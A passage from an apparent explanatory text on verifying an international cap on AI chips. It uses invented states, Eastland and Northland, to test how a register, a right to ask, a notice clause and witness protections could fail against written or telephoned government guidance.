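Unlike Article X, the notice clause covers decisions to relax a measure, because those are the dangerous ones under a cap. Sixty days' notice should give Southland time to do an extra count and discuss the change before it takes effect. The notice is confidential because firms that heard of a coming restriction would rush to buy. The parties would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, with an explanation due within two days.

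### Letters in Eastland, telephone calls in Northland

Eastland, another invented state, has accepted the same cap of 100,000 chips as Northland. Its trade ministry sends each large operator a letter setting a limit of 20,000 chips, while Northland's ministry still gives its instructions by telephone. Both states have accepted all six clauses, and each now wants to let one favoured operator double its holdings to 40,000 chips without telling Southland.

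| Clause | Where it fails in Eastland | Where it fails in Northland |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | It covers the letter, but the letter may refer to "conditions discussed at our meeting" | It covers the call, but does not help to prove that the call took place |
| Register | The ministry and the operator both leave the letter out, or the ministry blacks out the new limit | The official does not log the call, and the operator says nothing |
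| Right to ask | Eastland produces the letter on time and leaves out what officials said about it | Northland answers on time that it has no such instruction on file |
| Time limits | Every refusal arrives on the thirtieth day with the same standard reasons | Officials discourage firms from applying, so no deadline starts to run |
| Testimony | Only one firm received the letter, so the ministry can guess who reported it | Firms do not trust the protection, or have no proof of what they heard |
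| Notice | Eastland calls the change an emergency | Officials stop repeating an old request, and firms gradually conclude that it has lapsed |

Eastland would find it fairly hard to cheat just by sending the operator a new letter. The letter is dated and signed, and the operator will want to keep its copy as proof that it may exceed the old limit. If inspectors can compare the operator's files with the register, Eastland needs the operator's help to hide the letter, and the operator's lawyers may object.

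Eastland could more easily leave the old letter in the register and tell the operator in person that nobody will enforce it. The documents Southland can read would then all be authentic, but the policy they describe would no longer exist. Southland might be worse off than with no register if it had come to rely on the letters and was counting chips less often.

In Northland, the register reveals guidance only if officials record it honestly. The right to ask also works poorly, because the presumption applies only when Northland fails to reply, so a prompt denial avoids it. Southland could ask for a named official to certify, after questioning colleagues, that nobody had discussed chip limits with any operator. Signing a false certificate would carry more personal risk than sending a vague reply from a ministry, but Southland would still need evidence that the certificate was false.

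That evidence would most likely come from a firm. If the official calls all five operators and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. This assumes the operators decide independently. If all five fear the same ministry, the chance is probably lower. If the official calls only the favoured operator, that firm has no reason to complain, though a rival might complain if it notices the new chips.

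Large purchases are somewhat harder for officials to authorise by telephone alone. At $30,000 a chip, 20,000 more chips would cost the favoured operator $600 million, and its directors might refuse to spend that on the strength of a conversation. They could ask for a letter or at least write a note of the call, and inspectors could find either. An operator told only not to buy chips takes much less risk in relying on an official's word. The clauses may therefore work somewhat better for detecting secret permission to exceed a cap than for detecting secret pressure not to buy foreign chips.

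Disclosure duties would also reduce what Southland has to prove. In a WTO dispute, it would have to establish the content and reach of an unwritten rule. Under the register clause, a single unrecorded call from an official to an operator is a breach, whether or not the operator complied. A dated note, a telephone record and a witness might be enough to prove it. Northland could reply that the official forgot to make the entry. That would be believable once or twice, so the agreement would have to set the number of missing entries at which Southland could reject that excuse.
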